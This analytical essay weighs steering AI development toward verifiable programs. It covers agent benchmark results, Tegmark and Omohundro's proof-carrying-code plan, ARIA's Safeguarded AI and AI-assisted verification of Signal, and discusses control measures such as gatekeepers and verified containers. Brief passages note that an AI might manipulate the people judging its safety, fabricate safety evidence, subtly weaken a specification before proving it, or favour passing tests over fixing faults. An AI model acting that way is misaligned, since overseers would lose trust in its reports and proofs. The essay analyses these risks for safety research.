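AI systems became very good at this during 2026. The best verified score on a set of unpublished games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that preserved more of its reasoning between requests. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the second kind of software, as Faisal (2026) reports in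 *ARC Prize 2026*.

The software around a model can make a big difference. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, which, like Tycho, plans with a tested program that encodes each game's rules. NVIDIA (2026) built another agent system, AVO.

| Model | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Added Schema | 13.33% | 95.35% |
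| Claude Opus 5 | Added AVO | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | Preserved more of its reasoning | 54.8% | 99.9% |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, and Schema got a second attempt at games on which it had scored below 80. The model's weights stayed the same within each row, which supports the view that much of what makes an agent effective is separate from the model. But developers added the missing parts within months, which weakens the hope that the parts will stay separate.

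The Schema result also comes from the public games, which are a weaker test. *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) found that strategies that need no intelligence work on all 25 public games, and that ten took only a single blind step. The benchmark's designers accept that random play may beat a game's easy first level, but they tested the later levels against a million random steps. GPT-6 Astra's scores are better evidence of goal-setting because they come from unpublished games.

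### Four questions for an inspector

An inspector can't search code for desires, but can look for the parts that a system normally needs to pursue a goal:

- **A model of the world.** Does the program predict what would happen if it took some action?
- **A ranking of outcomes.** Does it score those predictions, or test them for success?
- **A search over actions.** Does it compare several actions before choosing one?
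- **Memory between runs.** Does it save anything that a later run will read?

| | Sorting routine | Route planner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the world | No | Yes, a road map | Yes, mostly in a neural network |
| Ranking of outcomes | No | Yes, by travel time | Yes, partly in a neural network |
| Search over actions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Memory between runs | No | Not in a simple one | Often, in files and notes |

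A sorting routine does not rank outcomes or search, though a careless inspector might think it does because it compares numbers and contains loops. The numbers are its input, not predictions about the effects of its actions, and a fixed rule determines each step.

The route planner has three of the four parts and is still fairly safe. It pursues a destination only until it has printed a route, and it can't do anything if the driver ignores the directions. An inspector can find the line that calculates travel time and change it to calculate distance instead. If the planner also steers the car, the same code needs to be checked much more carefully because its mistakes can hurt people.

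The coding agent can have all four parts. The inspector can read the loop that runs its tools, which is ordinary code, and its notes, which are text. But the agent's expectations about what an edit will do, and any preference for passing tests over fixing the fault, are mostly in the neural network's weights, so the inspector has to judge them from the agent's behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra shows that even the memory can be hard to read. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a note from one of its games that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)". The note records a hub's level and orientation, and a patient reader could learn the notation. But the software that raised the score to 99.9% also preserved reasoning that people can't read. At least in this case, developers who insisted on readable memory would have given up a lot of performance. Marcus, a longtime advocate of symbolic models, welcomed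 Astra's use of them but complained that outsiders still know little about how the system works.

The inspector also has to examine the assembled system, because parts that are harmless on their own can add up to an agent:

```
plans = propose(state)
best = max(plans, key=lambda p: score(predict(state, p)))
run(best)
save(state)
```

Here `predict` is the model, `score` provides the ranking, the first two lines are the search, and `save` provides the memory. Each function could come from a different library entry that passed inspection years earlier, and four lines are enough to join them.

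A program can also pursue a goal without any of the four parts. Suppose a route planner works out the best turn at every junction in a city for reaching the airport, and someone stores the results in a table. The table contains no search and makes no predictions, but a car that follows it will reach the airport from anywhere in the city. The inspector should therefore also use Yudkowsky's outside view as a test: start the program from many situations, put obstacles in its way, and see whether it keeps reaching the same result.

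DreamCoder has three of the four parts in a limited form. It searches over programs, checks them against the examples, ranks them by length, and keeps its library and guidance network from one round to the next. But it has no model of the world beyond its tasks, so it can't account for what its programs might do there. It is therefore reasonable to treat DreamCoder as a tool while its tasks involve lists and drawings. To write programs that run a power grid or a company, a synthesizer would need to find or build a model of the world, and it could save that model in its library for other programs to use.

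## Deciding whether to steer AI development toward programs

An auditor has to judge whatever system a developer has built, but governments, funders and companies can influence which kinds of system developers build. If programs are easier to check than neural networks, it might be worth steering AI development toward them, even if that means giving up some speed or ability.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

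Tegmark and Omohundro make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. Distilling neural networks into code is only one part of it. The whole plan has three steps:

1. AI systems, including neural networks, discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these discoveries into proof-carrying code.
3. Industry adopts a worldwide standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code with a valid proof.

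People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. People could write that themselves, since a checker for the Metamath proof system takes only about 300 lines of Python.

Without the third step, anyone could ignore the first two. Tegmark and Omohundro would start by protecting nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Their example is terrorists who use AI to design a virus and drones to release it. Under their plan, the design software, the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof that the result was safe for people before producing a design, making DNA or taking off, so the terrorists would have to defeat all three checks.

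The same hardware could enforce other limits. For example, a chip might need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, so a regulator could shut down an AI system by no longer issuing them.

A strict version of the third step would make the first step impossible, because the neural networks that make the discoveries also need hardware to run on, and Tegmark and Omohundro think such networks are too messy to verify easily. Their plan leaves some room for these networks, since the standard would require only specifications that match the risk. A laboratory could perhaps run an unverified network inside a verified container that sends its output only to a proof checker. But the most capable system would still be a neural network, and safety would depend on the container.

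### The "only path" argument

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem (not his better-known incompleteness theorem), by which any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof from the axioms, they must allow some situation in which it fails. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

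The theorem is about descriptions of systems, and a description can differ from the real system. Suppose an engineer describes an electric lock with a single axiom, that it opens if and only if the voltage on its wire goes above 20 volts. The engineer can't prove that the lock stays shut, because the axiom allows a 24-volt battery. If the real battery supplies only 12 volts, the lock stays shut anyway. Adding an axiom that the voltage never goes above 12 would make the proof easy, but that axiom would be false if a burglar connected a stronger battery.

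Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a computer has a finite number of states, so an engineer could in principle describe it completely. Their argument works for a complete description, because if the computer can't reach any unsafe state, a list of all the states it can reach proves this. But a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10<sup>301</sup> possible states, so the proof might be far too long to write down. So a system can be safe even if nobody can find a proof of it.

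An attacker may also be unable to find a weakness that does exist. Nobody can prove that a message encrypted with an ordinary 128-bit key is unreadable without the key, because someone could guess the key. But trying every key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years. Cryptographers usually prove a weaker claim, such as that breaking a system is at least as hard as solving a problem nobody knows how to solve quickly. An AI might discover a shortcut, but the completeness theorem gives no reason to expect one.

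Safety proofs have further gaps when they cover physical systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves raise a more immediate worry, which is that an attacker can hide a capacitor in a chip. The capacitor charges a little whenever the chip runs a certain rare instruction, and eventually opens a backdoor. A proof about the chip's logic would not cover the capacitor. They suggest verified manufacturing and tamper detection, but both would need accurate models of physical attacks.

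They argue more convincingly that a powerful AI could manufacture evidence that it is safe or manipulate the people who judge that evidence, but could not make a false theorem true. This is a good reason to ask for proofs where people can get them, though it doesn't show that other methods must fail.

The argument from Gödel's theorem doesn't favour programs over neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro say that even an inscrutable AI could be required to prove that each action it recommends is safe. They prefer code because they expect it to be much easier to verify, which is a practical judgement and doesn't follow from the theorem.

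### How Safeguarded AI changed course

The British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) runs Safeguarded AI, a programme based on ideas similar to those of the guaranteed safe AI framework. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which checks the AI's proposals before they take effect.

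The programme soon had to change because AI improved faster than its founders expected. David Dalrymple, its first director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple cancelled the competition for this funding just before applications closed, because general models seemed likely to gain the same abilities soon. The £18 million set aside for the team went into tools for modelling and verification.

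ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It had hoped these projects would show a safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised thesis of May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient instead.

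Safeguarded AI now has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. It is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group attacks their work during each sprint, according to SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter in which Ammann invited applications.

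The programme still allows neural networks. Ammann's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, includes systems in which a neural network controls a machine and a separate mathematical certificate shows that the result is safe. One traditional certificate is a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. If it falls at every step until the system reaches its resting point, the system must settle. As with a proof, checking such a function is much easier than finding it, so another opaque neural network could do the search.

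### Verifying Signal

The Beneficial AI Foundation, where Tegmark works on verification, builds tools that make verified software easier to inspect. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark, 2026) describes VeriLib, which maps the functions in a project and shows which have specifications and proofs. It also lists every unfinished proof and every assumption, with a reason. This could save an auditor a lot of work, but a list of assumptions in the code would probably not have revealed the bug in Lean's runtime that affected lean-zip, because that bug was in the software underneath the code.

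In April 2026 the foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, announced Signal Shot (Bhargavan 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). Lean FRO (2026) calls it a "public moonshot" to verify the protocol behind the Signal messaging app and its implementation in Rust. Signal is a partner. One group of volunteers and researchers proves that the protocol is secure on paper, while another proves that individual Rust functions are correct. Later stages are meant to connect the two. The foundation says that people write the specifications and AI agents can write the proofs.

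Google DeepMind connected the protocol to real code first, in November 2026. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe a system that worked like this:

- People guided an AI agent in writing specifications in Lean.
- The researchers used a mathematical description of how a common type of processor carries out machine instructions.
- A team of AI agents searched for proofs about Signal's compiled code.
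- The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel confirmed that it met the approved specification.

The agents proved that Signal's code provides forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read older messages. They also proved that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but people have to trust only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. At 300 lines an hour, reading those would take about 87 hours, compared with nearly 22,000 hours for the proofs. So verification has reduced the amount people need to read by a factor of 250, though it hasn't removed the need entirely.

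*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that says the project took four weeks. The project found no new vulnerabilities. When the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known faults, the system identified the faults and showed that the proofs could not succeed. This is evidence that the specifications ruled out at least some faulty code.

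The proofs apply to a test program built around the code for one-to-one messages, not to the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and attacks that exploit clues such as timing (*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*). WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proofs don't cover its software.

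### Cognitive software

The London start-up Conjecture proposes changing how developers build AI, but does not require proofs. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) warn that AI on its current path is more likely to cause disaster than to deliver its benefits. They argue that developers should engineer AI as software rather than try to persuade a brain in a box to do what they want.

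Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI from separate components and using language models sparingly, for specific and predictable tasks. For example, an insurance claims system might use a language model to find the date on a scanned letter, then ordinary code to decide whether the claim was late. An auditor could read the rule about late claims and test the date-finding step separately.

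In 2025, when Conjecture was looking for partners, its *Tactics* advertised a product based on this approach that would let users "review every step of the process". The approach resembles Drexler's AI services and the programs that CaMeL writes. The advertisement is not evidence that the approach works for difficult tasks. People already know the steps in the insurance example, but they often don't know them for a task such as scientific research, which is partly why developers use general models.

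### The case for steering

The Signal project supports the most practical part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case. In 2023 they listed encrypted messaging among the valuable problems that would be easier to specify than AGI, and part of it has now been solved. Such proofs would be useful even if nobody ever built a program-based general AI.

Formal proofs about code may become more valuable as AI gets better at finding bugs. Ammann argues in the SoTA letter that this ability helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders also have to install each fix, which can take a long time in a hospital or a power station. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs before an attacker starts looking, but it won't help with a stolen password or a bug in unverified code.

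The effort needed for proof is falling quickly. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey (2026) writes that AI now lets one researcher do in weeks what used to take months. Sergey has an interest in this claim because he co-founded &Truth, a company that plans to prove software correct, but Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries and DeepMind's four-week project suggest the same trend.

Investors seem to agree, as &Truth raised $70 million in its first funding round (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). Other groups are working on the layers beneath ordinary software. Fonseca, in *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, mentions a project to describe the instruction language of Nvidia's chips in Lean, so that people can prove things about the code that runs on them. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would need work like this, though this work is still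 very far from producing a chip that runs only verified programs.

### Objections and replies

The abilities people want from AI still come from neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this and would use networks for discovery, but deploy only the resulting code. That could work for a task with a stable method, such as compressing files. It is less convincing for general intelligence, which has to deal with new problems after deployment. The deployed program might be much less capable unless it called a neural network for new problems, in which case it would not have replaced the network.

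Turning a network into code may also require having AGI first, as Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn, unless a second AI can extract the code. AI has become far better at writing programs since 2023, and nobody has lost control of it so far. But researchers have extracted complete programs only from small networks trained on simple tasks. A government that made conversion compulsory today would be relying on a method that nobody has shown to work on a large language model.

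A country or company that gave up neural networks could fall behind rivals that kept them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling the hardware, since few companies can make the most advanced chips. This might slow a rival down, but chips that people already own would keep running, and so would AI models that anyone can download. It is also discouraging that Safeguarded AI's leaders gave up on reaching international agreement in time, even though the rule they wanted was less demanding. Falling behind rivals is much less of a concern when verifying ordinary software, because a bank with a verified login system is harder to break into whether or not other banks have one.

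Better program synthesis could speed up AI development as well as make it safer. Dalrymple said that AI companies could use ARIA's free tools to train their next models, because they are always looking for difficult new tasks, and sees this as a benefit for both sides, since a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. However, a model that gets better at writing correct programs also gets better at building AI systems. One public programme would probably speed this up only slightly, given how much AI companies already spend on coding. But if the companies will develop these skills anyway, public money would do more good on work they may neglect, such as writing specifications and deploying verified software.

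Using AI for verification also creates a circular problem. Ammann says that AI can help without people having to trust it blindly, but admits that how much it helps still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. A model might write a valid proof for a specification that it had subtly weakened. People can guard against this by reviewing the specification themselves, which is feasible for 26,000 lines but gets harder as systems grow.

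### Three policies

Governments and funders have at least three options. They could replace neural networks entirely, require verified code around critical systems, or pay for research in case program-based AI becomes practical.

| Policy | Who has to act | What it might cost | A result that would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace neural networks | Nearly all governments, chipmakers and AI companies | Possibly trillions of dollars, plus lost abilities | The extracted code keeps only a small part of the original models' ability |
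| Require verified code around critical systems | Regulators and operators in one country or industry | Probably millions of pounds per major component, plus upkeep | Verified systems suffer as many successful attacks as similar unverified ones |
| Fund research as a hedge | A few public or private funders | Tens of millions of pounds | Nobody uses the tools after the funding ends |

**Replacing neural networks** would need the widest cooperation, and nobody has a serious estimate of the cost. Tegmark and Omohundro ask whether human survival would be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion (the world economy was about $105 trillion in 2023), but they don't calculate what replacement would cost. Even a huge sum would be worth spending if the plan would prevent extinction and nothing else could, but the "only path" argument doesn't establish either point.

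Before choosing this policy, governments should at least run the extraction test described earlier, with the original models switched off. If the code kept most of the models' abilities, the policy would be worth considering again. However good the code was, the policy could still fail if one major chip-producing country refused to go along with it.

**Requiring verified code** is much less demanding for everyone. A regulator could begin with widely shared components that have clear specifications, such as encryption libraries, login systems and the software that confines AI agents. The agents themselves could remain neural networks.

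Some funders already pay for work of this kind. ARIA offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per cybersecurity team, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* describes a $20 million initiative to verify parts of the foundation's blockchain software. For that initiative, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero translated cryptographic code already in use into Lean and had AI systems prove it correct (*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, 2026).

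These are research budgets, so they are only a rough guide to what a legal requirement would cost. A company would also have to repeat some of the proofs whenever it changed its software. The rule could do harm if companies delayed urgent security fixes to wait for new proofs, or wrote weak specifications in order to pass. Regulators would therefore need to approve the specification as well as check the proof, and allow emergency repairs.

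A fair test would compare successful attacks on verified and unverified versions of similar components. ARIA's independent attackers could help with this. Regulators should also count attacks that bypass the verified component, because the whole system is no safer if attackers switch to another way in and succeed.

**Funding research** needs no agreement between countries and commits nobody to a particular kind of AI. A funder with a budget like Safeguarded AI's (£59 million over about three and a half years) can support tools for writing specifications, methods for extracting programs, and trials of whether people understand the results.

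Research funded as a hedge can continue for years without producing results, so funders should decide in advance what would make them stop. One such sign would be that the share of a model's abilities that researchers can extract hasn't risen over several years. Funders should also track who uses the tools. If AI companies use them to train more capable models but few operators use them to secure real systems, the research programme is mostly speeding up AI development.

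The second and third policies work well together. Unlike the first, they don't depend on program-based AI ever matching neural networks, which nobody has shown it can do.

### What current law favours

The main laws on advanced AI do not favor programs over neural networks. The European Union's AI Act covers both machine-learning and logic-based systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations.

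These thresholds might favour program search by accident. A system that did little training but a lot of searching could stay below them, even if it was as capable as a large neural network. European regulators can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, which partly closes this gap.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses also require systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. A readable program might meet this requirement more easily than a neural network, but a well-documented network could meet it too. Neither law requires a mathematical proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to the approval of new drugs, but drug regulators rely on statistical evidence from clinical trials. A licensing system modelled on drug approval would more naturally require test results than mathematical proofs from AI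 developers.
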